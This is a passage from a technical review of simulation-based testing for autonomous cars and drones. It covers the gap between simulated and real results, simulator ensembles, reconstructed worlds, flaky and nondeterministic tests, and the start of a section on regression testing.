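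Research has concentrated on sensors. Of the 235 studies, 84 dealt only with sensors, 21 only with the vehicle's response to commands and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. Just two modelled the timing of the vehicle's computer to narrow the gap between simulation and reality.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same test in a simulator and on a real vehicle, then comparing the sensor data, the vehicle's path and the pass-or-fail result.

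The Fréchet distance and dynamic time warping are two common measures for comparing paths. The Fréchet distance is roughly the largest separation between two paths when you follow both from start to finish. Dynamic time warping matches the points of one path to those of the other and adds up the distances between them. If two paths of 100 points run 0.5 m apart throughout, the Fréchet distance is 0.5 m and the sum is 50 m. If they coincide except for ten points that are 5 m apart, the sum is still 50 m, but the Fréchet distance is 5 m. In a narrow street, the 5 m separations are more worrying than a constant 0.5 m.

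Some defects show up only when real and simulated results are compared. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes using simulation to find conditions in which a real car could safely attempt a fast reversing turn, then comparing the real turns with 98 simulated ones. The real and simulated cars went through the same rotation, but the comparison exposed one such defect.

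Simulated and real-world verdicts can disagree in two ways. In a false alarm, the vehicle fails in simulation but would pass in reality, while in a missed failure, it passes in simulation but would fail in reality.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compares simulated tests with track runs of the same tests, using a real car running Apollo. Simulation had predicted failures in two of the tests. In eight real runs of those two tests, the car drove unsafely in five and safely in three. In one of the unsafe runs, it kept inching forward while the pedestrian hesitated, until it hit the pedestrian. Another test was safe in simulation, with 5.85 m to spare, but the real car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian.

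Stocco's lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), give similar figures for a lane-keeping network that drove both a small real car and a simulated version of it. When the researchers corrupted the camera images, 58% of the failures occurred in both settings and 42% in only one. Simulation is therefore a fairly good way to find failures worth checking, but it is a poor substitute for testing them on a real vehicle.

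### One small car, four ways to test it

The most informative comparison so far separates the causes of the gap. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small electric car on indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested it in four settings:

- software-in-the-loop, with simulated sensors and a simulated car
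- vehicle-in-the-loop, with simulated sensors and the real car
- mixed reality, in which the real car drives and a computer inserts virtual objects into its real camera images and lidar data
- fully real driving

Two driving systems took the tests. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other was a modular system that detected obstacles by lidar and then planned a path around them. On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight sections. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a different room, which the camera network had not seen in training. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road:

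| System and course | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

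The car failed 7 of 29 real runs and 5 of 29 software-in-the-loop runs. Those totals look similar, but pairing the runs course by course gives a very different picture:

| | Failed in reality | Passed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed in simulation** | 0 | 5 (false alarms) |
| **Passed in simulation** | 7 (missed failures) | 17 |

The simulation missed every real failure, and all the failures it produced were false alarms.

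Missed failures, where the software passes in simulation but would fail in the real world, matter most because engineers rarely investigate a passed test. Investigating a false alarm takes some time but may reveal an error in the simulator. After a missed failure, the fault can remain in the software until the vehicle encounters the situation in operation.

An overall agreement rate can hide missed failures. If a vehicle would fail 10 of 1,000 tests in reality, a simulator that passes it on all 1,000 agrees with reality 99% of the time but finds none of the failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the full table of simulated and real verdicts. Only 8 of the studies they surveyed reported any pass/fail or disengagement rates.

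Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as real-world testing on every course. For the modular system on the hard course, it also reproduced the collisions in the same place. It needs a real car, a track and a tracking system, so it can't replace thousands of simulated runs and is better suited to checking the most important ones.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco conclude that sensor errors mattered more than errors in the car's motion. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing almost eliminated the motion errors, but the camera network still failed all five runs on the hard course because its input images were still simulated.

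The numbers are a weak basis for generalising. The car was toy-sized and the simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, and the researchers say that both may have widened the gap. There were also few runs. If the modular system's true failure rate on the hard course were the same in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as four failures against none would still happen about once in 13 such comparisons.

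### A crude model that is good enough

In a further experiment that supports this result, the researchers bypassed the lidar on the hard course and gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the Fréchet distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The real failures had therefore come from errors in detecting obstacles, which the simulation made too easy.

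The same simple simulator was misleading for the whole system but adequate for the planner by itself. A team checking whether its planner leaves enough room around a box needs roughly correct steering and braking but not realistic shadows, and it has to test detection some other way. All eight real runs passed, however, so the experiment does not show that the simulator would reproduce a planner failure.

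### A realistic picture that misleads

Conversely, a simulated image can look excellent and still lack the one thing that matters. A standard measure of how closely two images match is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e}$$

where e is the typical error of a pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Instant NuRec* (2026) presents a method that reconstructs a driving scene of 10 to 20 seconds in about 1.5 seconds and scores 28.26 dB, 2 dB better than the best alternative tested. That corresponds to a typical error of about 10 brightness levels.

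If a reconstruction of this quality also erased a distant pedestrian, 15 pixels wide and 40 high, from a 1920 × 1080 image, and each of those 600 pixels changed by 100 levels, the score would drop only to 28.13 dB. The image would still score higher than the alternatives, but the software would drive on as if the road were clear.

According to Stocco, researchers used neural networks to turn simulated images into realistic ones, then compared image-quality scores with the behaviour of driving software. The two best measures that compare individual images had correlations of no more than 0.30 with the software's behaviour, and some measures correlated in the wrong direction. Measures that compare whole sets of images did better, with correlations of up to 0.86, but a tester can't use them to find which image lacks a pedestrian. A more useful check is whether the software makes the same decision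 when given the real image and the simulated one.

### When simulators agree with each other

Many teams can't afford a digital twin, a simulated copy of one particular vehicle, so they use general-purpose simulators instead. These often give different results for the same test. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), the same lane-keeping software drove a 70 m road with three bends in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

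One response is to count a failure only if several simulators agree. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues call this approach "digital siblings" in *Two is Better Than One* (2023). They generated roads in Udacity and in BeamNG, ran each road in both, and combined the results for similar roads and driving behaviour. They then checked how well the combined failure rates predicted those in a digital twin of a small electric car.

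The combination predicted better than either simulator did. Stocco's slides give these correlations with the digital twin for three lane-keeping networks, apparently for each simulator alone and then for the pair:

| Network | One simulator | The other | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Chauffeur | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Epoch | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The gain is substantial for the first two networks and small for the third. But the digital twin is also a simulation, so the study shows only that results from two simulators can predict results from a third.

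Digital siblings combine results only after each search has finished, so a search can waste time on failures peculiar to one simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco instead ran every candidate road in two simulators during the search, and favoured roads where the car strayed far from its lane in both. On average, 70% of the failures they found recurred across simulators, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single-simulator searches. More than half of the failures from single-simulator searches therefore depended on the choice of simulator, which is a strong reason to rerun failures in another simulator before debugging.

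They call failures that recur across simulators "valid" and assume that they show a true defect in the software. This is plausible only if the simulators make different mistakes. Suppose each of two simulators raises a false alarm in 20% of the tests that the real car would pass and misses 20% of the real failures. If their errors are independent, counting only joint failures cuts false alarms to 4% but raises missed failures to 36%. If their errors coincide completely, both rates stay at 20%, even though the agreement makes the team more confident.

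Requiring both simulators to agree on a failure therefore suits a team with too many bugs to investigate. For a team deciding whether a car is safe, it is better to investigate a failure that appears in either simulator.

Different simulated tests can share the same error. On the hard course in the small-car study, the camera network failed every run in both software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop testing but passed every real-world run. Both settings were wrong because they used the same simulated images. Biagiola and colleagues also gave their simulators the same scenery, a two-lane asphalt road on a flat green plane, so neither could test the effect of worn markings or a kerb.

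The same caution applies to benchmarks. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the second version of NAVSIM, which adds pre-rendered views from positions near the recorded path, agreed closely with a closed-loop simulator for 83 planners. This is good evidence that NAVSIM can replace the closed-loop test, which needs more computation, but it doesn't show that either predicts performance on real roads. Disagreement is more conclusive, because if two simulators produce different verdicts on the same test, at least one verdict must be wrong.

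### A real drone flight and its simulated neighbours

*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, starts from a real drone flight. A drone running PX4 took off to 3 m in an empty car park, flew to a point about 20 m away and landed. On the way, it autonomously avoided a cargo container 12 m long, 2.5 m wide and 2.5 m high.

Their tool, SURREAL (later renamed Surrealist), recreates such a flight from its log. Replaying the recorded commands would not be enough, since the real and simulated drones differ in weight, motor power and sensor accuracy. The tool searches for surroundings that make the simulated drone fly the same path:

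1. It places a box near the route and flies the mission in Gazebo five times.
2. It averages the five paths and compares the result with the real path by dynamic time warping.
3. It moves, resizes or rotates the box, starting with steps of 4 m or 30°, and keeps any change that brings the paths closer.
4. If a step makes the match worse in both directions, it halves the step and tries again.

Khatiri and colleagues ran the search ten times from each of two starting positions:

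| | First start | Second start |
|---|---|---|
| Summed difference, before → after | 384 → 63 | 116 → 59 |
| Fréchet distance, before → after | 6.9 m → 1.1 m | 2.3 m → 1.1 m |

The remaining difference is about as large as the simulator's own variation between runs, so the match could hardly have been better. Repeated runs of one simulated flight with identical settings gave averaged paths that differed from each other by 58.5 on the summed measure.

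A simulation can reproduce the drone's path without accurately reproducing its surroundings, though. The search began with a cube 3 m on each side. In the best run, it moved the cube 2 m, turned it by 30° and made it 2.8 m taller, which still left it very unlike the 12 m container. The researchers argue that the exact obstacle doesn't matter if the drone flies the same way. That is true for this mission, but on another mission, a drone flying along the container's far end would meet an obstacle in reality and empty air in the simulation.

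The second part of the study looked for harder tests close to an existing one. It started from a simulated flight with a similar plan, not from the reconstructed real one. The drone flew at 10 m towards a point 50 m away, around a box the size of a small building. SURREAL added a second box of the same size, 15 m to the side, where it did not affect the flight. It then moved this box to minimise

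$$D_{sum} + 2\,D_{min}$$

where D_sum is the smallest combined distance from any one point of the path to both boxes, and D_min is the drone's closest approach to either box.

Each of the ten searches tried at most 50 layouts, and all ten found one in which the drone sometimes crashed. On average, the drone hit a box in 25% of the simulated flights through the final layouts and came within 1.5 m of one in 84%. In the dangerous layout shown in the study, the search had moved the second box almost 8 m towards the first. At this intermediate distance, the drone took different routes from one run to the next. When the boxes were even closer together, it reliably went around them to the left.

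This is a useful discovery about the planner if it holds for a real drone, but Khatiri and colleagues did not fly a real drone through any of the generated layouts. A check with soft obstacles would be cheap. If a real drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle as often as the simulated one did, it would have a 0.4% chance of keeping its distance on three flights in a row, so three safe flights would be strong evidence of a false alarm.

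There is much less evidence for drones than for cars. The study reproduced one real flight around one obstacle in one car park. It shows that a simulation can be fitted to a past flight, which is easier than predicting a future one.

### Worlds reconstructed from recordings

Reconstruction is meant to narrow the sensor gap by building the simulated world from real images. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a full-size Volkswagen on a 450 m residential street in Munich. A neural network steered from camera images while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers rebuilt the street and its parked cars in CARLA, then ran the network with either CARLA's own images or images produced by Gaussian splatting from a recording of the real street.

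| | Real street | Reconstructed images | CARLA's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |

CARLA's images caused false alarms in every run, and the reconstruction removed them. This result agrees with the small-car study and extends its finding to a real street.

The car still didn't drive quite as it had in reality. In the reconstruction, it was outside the corridor of the real runs 67% of the time, by an average of half a metre. This didn't change the verdict on an empty street, but it could next to an opening car door. The real car also never failed, so the experiment cannot show whether the reconstruction would reproduce a real failure. The tool recreates only parked cars, so the results don't cover moving traffic.

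AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open simulator, applies reconstruction on a much larger scale. In the contest that KE:SAI helps to organise, driving systems are tested on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. Each system must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and has a target of one new plan every tenth of a second, so the contest takes some account of timing.

The behaviour of other road users is less realistic. *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes an entry to the contest, notes that in one of the two tracks other road users replay their recorded movements. A car behind may therefore run into the tested vehicle, as in some of the searches described earlier. The contest ranks systems by their simulated driving, so a high rank is not evidence that AlpaSim matches real-world conditions.

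### Worlds generated by a network

A network that generates a simulated world can also invent details. It might draw a gap in a barrier, change a traffic light from red to green or let a cyclist disappear behind a van and never return. CARLA's internal state records the colour of the light, so the test oracle can rely on it. If the network's image shows a different colour from the one the oracle assumes, software that correctly obeys the image gets the wrong verdict.

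*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks of a simulated world. The researchers first drove the recorded human path through 90 generated events and completed all of them, so the simulation did not make the events impossible to complete. They also gave the driving software the original images and the simulation's versions of them. The endpoints of its four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 m, and its decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of frames.

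This is the right kind of check because it measures what the software does rather than how good the picture looks. But a median doesn't measure the worst cases. With 100 frames per event (an invented number), 1% of the frames would be 90. These would be harmless if they were scattered over uneventful moments, but they could affect every verdict if one occurred in each event just when the car had to stop.

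The comparison also used only views that the real camera had recorded. Once the software steers elsewhere, the network has to generate more of the scene that the camera did not record, and there is no original image to compare with the result. Researchers could test this by driving the same street twice, on paths a metre or two apart, and using the first recording to predict the second.

### Correcting for a simulator's errors

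Developers can also accept that a simulator is wrong and use real drives to correct it. Sim2Val, a method from NVIDIA, does this with a statistical technique called control variates. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar y - \beta\,(\bar x_{paired} - \bar x_{all})$$

where ȳ is the average result of some real drives, x̄_paired the average for simulations of the same drives, x̄_all the average for a much larger set of simulations, and β how much the real result typically changes when the simulated one changes by one.

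Suppose a car brakes hard 2.0 times per route on 100 real routes and 3.0 times in simulations of the same routes. Over 10,000 simulated routes, the average is 2.6, so the 100 routes were harder than usual. With β = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 2.0 − 0.5 × (3.0 − 2.6) = 1.8. The simulator exaggerates hard braking, but this largely cancels out because the formula subtracts one simulated average from the other.

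With many simulations, the technique reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. NVIDIA says that AlpaSim reduced the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83%. By this formula, an 83% reduction implies a correlation of about 0.91, and a team would need only about a sixth as much real driving for the same precision.

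That is the most direct evidence for AlpaSim's realism among these results, although it comes from the company that makes the simulator, which reports only the best case. The technique also requires enough real events to measure the correlation. This is possible for hard braking, which happens every day, but not for fatal crashes in a fleet that has had none.

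## Repeatability: replaying a test and getting the same result

Comparing a simulated drive with a real one, or one software version with another, is much harder if repeating the same test gives different results. In CARLA, the outcome varied between runs in 31% of the scenarios in one benchmark and 44% in another. A developer who can't reproduce a crash will struggle to find its cause or to tell whether a fix has worked.

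### Determinism, repeatability and reproducibility

A simulation is deterministic if the same starting state and the same actions always produce exactly the same result. Testers often need only repeatability, meaning that runs on one machine agree to within a stated tolerance. Reproducibility, meaning that another team gets the same result on its own machine, is harder because a different graphics card or software version may calculate slightly differently. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, simulated a warehouse robot in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and found the simulator repeatable bit for bit. They still never combined results from different simulator versions or graphics card types.

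A repeatable simulator can still be inaccurate. If the simulated brakes are always 10% too strong, every run will give the same wrong result.

### The limits of log replay

Log replay gives the software the same recorded inputs each time and works well for detection faults. If the software missed a cyclist in a recorded image, engineers can run it on the same image repeatedly. The recording becomes misleading once new software acts differently from the software that was running when the recording was made.

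A simulator can compute new sensor data for the car's new position, but that isn't enough if the other road users still follow their recorded paths. Suppose the recorded car drove at 15 m/s with another car 20 m behind it at the same speed. If the new software brakes at 3 m/s², the recorded follower keeps going at 15 m/s and hits the car after 3.7 seconds. A car that arrives two seconds late can also hit a pedestrian who, in the recording, crossed just after it had passed.

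Road users that react to the tested car remove these artificial crashes, but the test result then depends on how the tester models those road users. If the follower brakes as hard as the car ahead, each second of reaction time uses up 15 m of the gap. It stops 5 m behind the car if it reacts in 1 second, but crashes if it takes 1.5 seconds.

Reactive traffic also makes software versions harder to compare. If the new version drives slightly faster, a car that used to cut in ahead of it may merge behind it instead, so the test no longer contains a cut-in. One compromise is to replay the recorded traffic until the tested car has strayed from the recording by, say, a metre, and let the other cars react from then on.

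### Why identical tests diverge

| Cause | What varies between runs | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Physics steps of varying length | Speeds and distances | A fixed time step |
| Simulator and driving software running at their own pace | Which image a command responds to | Synchronous mode, in which each waits for the other |
| Threads (parallel strands of a program) finishing in a different order | The order of events and the rounding of sums | A fixed order, or a single processor core |
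| Graphics rendering | Late images, missing surface textures | Waiting for every image, loading textures first |
| A busy machine | Timing throughout the simulation | A limit on the load |
| Random traffic and sensor noise | What the car encounters | Fixed, recorded seeds |
| Randomness in the software under test | The car's decisions | Fixed seeds, logs of its internal messages |
| Different software versions | Almost anything | Containers |

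Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that game engines often use the time the last frame took as the length of the next physics step. Suppose an engine moves a braking car at its old speed for a whole step and only then lowers the speed. Braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 33.8 m with steps of 0.05 seconds and 34.3 m with steps of 0.1 seconds, so a computer that slows down during the test can add half a metre to the stopping distance.

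Rounding errors, which developers often blame for differences between runs, are repeatable as long as the computer does the sums in the same order. A typical computer gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001 for 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3, depending on which two numbers it adds first. Parallel threads and graphics processors can change that order from run to run. The tiny difference usually has no effect, but it can change a close decision, such as whether a gap in traffic is long enough for a merge.

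A random seed controls only the parts of a simulator that use it. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) note in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that pedestrians in CARLA move randomly even with the same seed. If one pedestrian is standing where another should appear, the simulator leaves out the second, so the number of pedestrians can also vary between runs.

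The software under test can make results vary between runs even when it makes no random choices. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the planners in Apollo and Autoware always produce the same plan from the same input. But each planner uses the latest messages from the other modules, and in a real-time simulation those messages arrive at slightly different times in each run, so the planner's input can differ.

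A container packages a program with the exact versions of the libraries it needs, so that another team can run the same software. Results can still vary because the container doesn't control the graphics card or how busy the machine is. Full logs of the seeds, settings, sensor readings and commands let engineers find the first moment at which two runs differ, though they don't prevent the variation.

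### Path deviations in CARLA

Chance and colleagues measured how much variation CARLA itself produces. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints at a T-junction, with no separate driving software under test. The researchers used synchronous mode and a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds, and ran each of six tests 1,000 times. They also ran other programs to load the processors by up to 95%.

For each road user and each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of its position across the runs. The table shows the largest value in each test:

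| Test | All results | At most 75% load, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The researchers set a tolerance of 1 cm, because a much looser one could not distinguish a collision from a near miss. Every test involving cars exceeded this tolerance when they included all the results. All six tests met it once they excluded data recorded after a collision and all runs above 75% load.

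They therefore suggest ending a test at the first collision. This loses little information if the verdict is only pass or fail, but the tester won't see any second crash that follows from the first. The load limit makes testing more expensive because a team that rents computers pays for capacity it can't use.

Large deviations can also be rare. In an earlier trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing none of these deviations and concluding that the simulator was deterministic.

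### How often the verdict changes

A few centimetres matter only if they change the verdict. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each test ten times. They checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles. The table gives the share of tests that both passed and failed, from the least to the most affected requirement:

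| Simulator and driving system | Flaky tests |
|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in controller | 4–16% |
| CARLA with Pylot (separate modules) | 0–6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser (one neural network) | 0–40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver | 22–74% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver, lane keeping only | 1% |

The last two rows have the same simulator and driver, so the flakiness rate depends on the tests as well as the simulator. The lane-keeping tests used a single-lane road with no other vehicles or obstacles.

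Amini and colleagues also counted tests in which only the score varied, such as the smallest distance to another car. They call this soft flakiness. It matters for automated search, which uses the score to choose the next scenarios and can be misled by a score that was good by chance.

Running every test ten times also revealed more failures. Pylot broke the rule on distance to other vehicles at least once in 66 of 1,000 random tests when each was run ten times, but in only 19 when each was run once. However, the ten runs per test took 10,000 simulations in total, and at the single-run rate, 10,000 different tests would have found about 190 failures. Reruns are therefore better for measuring how often a known test fails than for finding new failures.

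In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 benchmark scenarios ten times each in CARLA and found 31.3% of them potentially flaky. The driving system was TransFuser++, a neural network whose randomness they could control. For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same researchers then tested 220 shorter scenarios in a newer version of CARLA and found 96 (43.6%) flaky. Because the scenarios were different, the increase doesn't show that CARLA got worse.

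In one of the flakiest scenarios, another car cut in on a three-lane motorway, and ten runs had six different outcomes. In some runs the other car pulled ahead first, and the collision forced the tested car to stop. In others it stayed further back, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision and finished the route.

Both percentages probably overstate how often a test switches between pass and fail. Osikowicz and colleagues called a scenario flaky if the number of violations changed, so a run with one collision and a run with two counted as different even though both had failed.

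They also compared the sensor readings and commands from pairs of runs. In CARLA, the average similarity fell below 10% after 12 seconds. This figure makes the runs seem more different than they were, because it was calculated by multiplying together the similarities of all 480 readings and commands up to that point. If each reading and command were 99.5% alike between two runs, the product would be only 9%.

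In 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeated runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor readings, or 0.15 seconds. The researchers attribute this to the way CARLA sets up a scenario, so better start-up code might remove much of the variation.

MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, had no flaky scenarios in the 2025 study and 3 in 1,000 in the later one. The MetaDrive tests used a simpler driving system and had no pedestrians, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the simulator.

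Bulat and colleagues also found variation in CARLA when they ran one scenario five times with the same seed. They got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results. This agrees with Chance and colleagues' findings, but not with the early divergence in the 220 scenarios. The discrepancy may be because Osikowicz and colleagues compared complete sensor data, where even a slightly different image counts as a divergence.

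Bulat and colleagues included the variation in their results instead of trying to remove it. They narrowed the gap between two parked cars in 12 steps and looked for the width at which a driving system attempts to pass in half the runs, which they call a failure boundary. For TFv6, the best neural network they tested, the boundary was 2.82 m, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.06 m. With only three runs per width, the interval is nearly half a metre wide. CARLA's variation doesn't affect every result, though, as a rule-based driver had the same boundary with all three seeds.

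### Repeatability of drone simulations

There is much less evidence on drones. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) mentions that repeated simulations of a drone test can behave differently, but its data come from cars. The best evidence is still Khatiri and colleagues' work in Gazebo, described earlier, in which flights with identical settings varied and sometimes took different routes.

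PX4's lockstep should remove one cause of varying results, because the simulator waits for the autopilot. It may not cover an obstacle-avoidance program that runs separately and sends its own messages. Nobody seems to have published a drone version of the study by Chance and colleagues, repeating the same flight thousands of times at different machine loads. Such a study would take little computing power, since many drone tests need no camera images.

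### Why one run in five needs 14 runs

The earlier calculation for miles without a failure also applies to reruns. A fault that appears in one run in five has a 0.8ⁿ probability of not appearing in n runs. This probability first falls below 5% at 14 runs.

| Fault appears in | Chance of seeing it in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 run in 5 | 20% | 14 |
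| 1 run in 10 | 10% | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 1% | 299 |

Huai and colleagues describe a case in which Apollo had to pass a stationary car near a junction, where another car was waiting at a red light. In 4 of 20 simulations, Apollo drove up beside the waiting car, turned left from a straight-only lane and hit it. In the other 16, it stopped well behind. A developer who saw the crash, changed something and then got three clean runs might believe the fault was gone, but there is a 51% chance of getting three clean runs without any fix.

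Fourteen runs are enough only if the true crash rate is one in five. Four crashes in 20 runs are also compatible with a rate as low as about 6%, and at that rate 14 runs would have only a 58% chance of showing the fault.

The reruns take a long time in CARLA. Foster and colleagues' runs took 13 minutes on average, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. At that average, 14 runs take about three hours. Running all 605 versions of the right turn across a bicycle's path 14 times each would take 1,835 computer-hours, or about $3,700 at the price used earlier.

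Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before a large experiment to see how flaky they are. With five-minute scenarios, that takes 25 hours. Amini and colleagues instead trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's score would vary, so that testers need to repeat only the tests that are flagged. The classifiers scored 82% to 96% on a measure that combines how many flaky tests they catch with how often their flags are correct. Simulator ensembles, such as the one Sorokin and colleagues built, can also filter out failures that don't recur in a second simulator.

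### Replaying the planner's inputs

Huai and colleagues' tool, DeFT, makes failures repeatable. It records the messages between Apollo's modules during a simulation, works out which of them the planner used for each plan, and feeds the same combination to the planner again. Because the planner is deterministic, it makes the same bad plan every time. DeFT detected all 658 collision failures that eight test generators had found, and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

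This is log replay for a single module, and it has the same weakness. After a fix, the developer can check that the planner no longer makes the bad plan. To find out whether the new plan would have led to a safe drive, the developer has to run the full simulation, whose results can vary between runs.

### Delta debugging with flaky runs

Delta debugging shortens a failing test to the parts needed to reproduce the failure. It cuts the test into pieces, runs the test without some of them, and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. It repeats this with smaller pieces until it can't remove anything more without making the failure disappear.

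Delta debugging normally runs each shortened version of a test once, which doesn't work for flaky tests. If a shortened test still contains the fault but fails in only one run in five, the program will reject it 80% of the time. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) therefore run each shortened test several times, group similar failures, and check statistically that the shortened test fails in the same way as the original.

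That takes too long for slow simulators, so they also developed two faster versions. The first makes cuts provisionally and does the repeated checks only when necessary. The second also looks for stable moments in the simulation from which a shortened test can start.

Valle and colleagues' most useful finding is that the shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals, probably because shortening removed events that added variation without causing the fault. If shortening raised a test's failure rate from one run in five to four in five, a developer would need 2 runs instead of 14 to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The higher rate does not show how often the original situation ends in a failure. They tested the method on a lift control system and on a wheeled robot in Gazebo, so its value for cars and drones is plausible but not yet shown.

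### Estimating effects from fewer runs

Testers can answer some questions without reproducing any particular run. Foster and colleagues asked whether driving software performs equally well in a different model of car. They used causal inference, which starts from a diagram of what affects what, to work out which other factors they had to account for when comparing the cars, instead of running every scenario with both.

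One study measured driving by CARLA's penalty factor, which is 1 for a clean run and 0.5 for a collision with a pedestrian. For one neural network trained only in a Lincoln, switching to a small BMW lowered the factor by 0.111 on average. Using only half the data, with the Lincoln driving one half of the scenarios and the BMW the other, gave almost the same estimate, 0.115, with a somewhat wider margin of error.

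The method can also cope with missing data. The researchers wanted to know whether a newer version of CARLA ran more slowly, but heavier traffic slows the simulation too, and the standard logs don't record how many vehicles and pedestrians there were. They used the length of the route instead, because it affects computing time only through the amount of driving to simulate:

$$\text{computing time per simulated second} = \frac{\text{extra computing time per metre of route}}{\text{extra simulated time per metre of route}}$$

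For the same neural network, the result was 4.5 seconds in the old version and 6.8 in the new one. Modifying the software to count the traffic gave 4.5 and 6.7.

These savings are modest, since half the data for that network still meant hundreds of runs. The answers also depend on the diagram being right. For example, the estimate of computing time would be wrong if longer routes also tended to have heavier traffic. The method is suited to estimating average effects, and developers can't use it to find out why one particular run ended in a crash.

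### Whether some variation is realistic

Real drives never repeat exactly either, so a tester could reasonably treat a varying simulator as more realistic than a deterministic one. Amini and colleagues' results partly support this view. The researchers watched repeated runs of 40 flaky tests. In 28, the differences looked like normal driving, such as a car hitting another in some runs and narrowly missing it in others. In 11, the vehicles became unstable or left the road for no apparent reason. Only one test was physically impossible, because the streets disappeared beneath the car. The researchers advise against discarding the other 39.

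Variation in a simulator can look realistic and still occur at the wrong rate. Testers can measure how much real drivers vary in when they brake, and how much real gusts vary. In a simulator, a car's path can also shift because the graphics processor is busy, and the size of that shift has nothing to do with traffic. Message timing varies in a real car too, since its modules run at their own pace, but a desktop computer's delays are different from the car's.

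It is better to make the simulator as deterministic as possible and then add variation on purpose, using random seeds. The tester can draw 1,000 slightly different cut-ins from measured traffic to estimate a failure rate, then replay number 417 exactly to find out why the vehicle crashed. Accidental variation doesn't follow a realistic distribution, and the tester can't reliably replay a crash it causes.

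Until simulators allow this, flaky tests are still worth examining. The developers of SDC-Scissor, a test selection tool, discarded the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky (*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, 2022). That makes sense for keeping a training dataset clean. But if moving another car by a centimetre decides whether the tested car crashes, the software has almost no safety margin in that situation, and its developers should want to know that.

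## Regression testing: checking each software change

Developers rerun regression tests after changing the software to check that what worked before still works. Simulation suits regression testing because developers can run the old and new versions in the same situations. But a large suite of tests takes a long time to run, pass/fail results vary between runs, and tests built from past failures reveal little about new ones.

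### From a failure to a stored test

In the earlier search example, a car took 0.6 seconds to start braking and hit a vehicle that cut in 24 m ahead. A team would handle such a failure roughly like this:

1. Store the scenario with its random seed, its pass criterion and the versions of the software and simulator.
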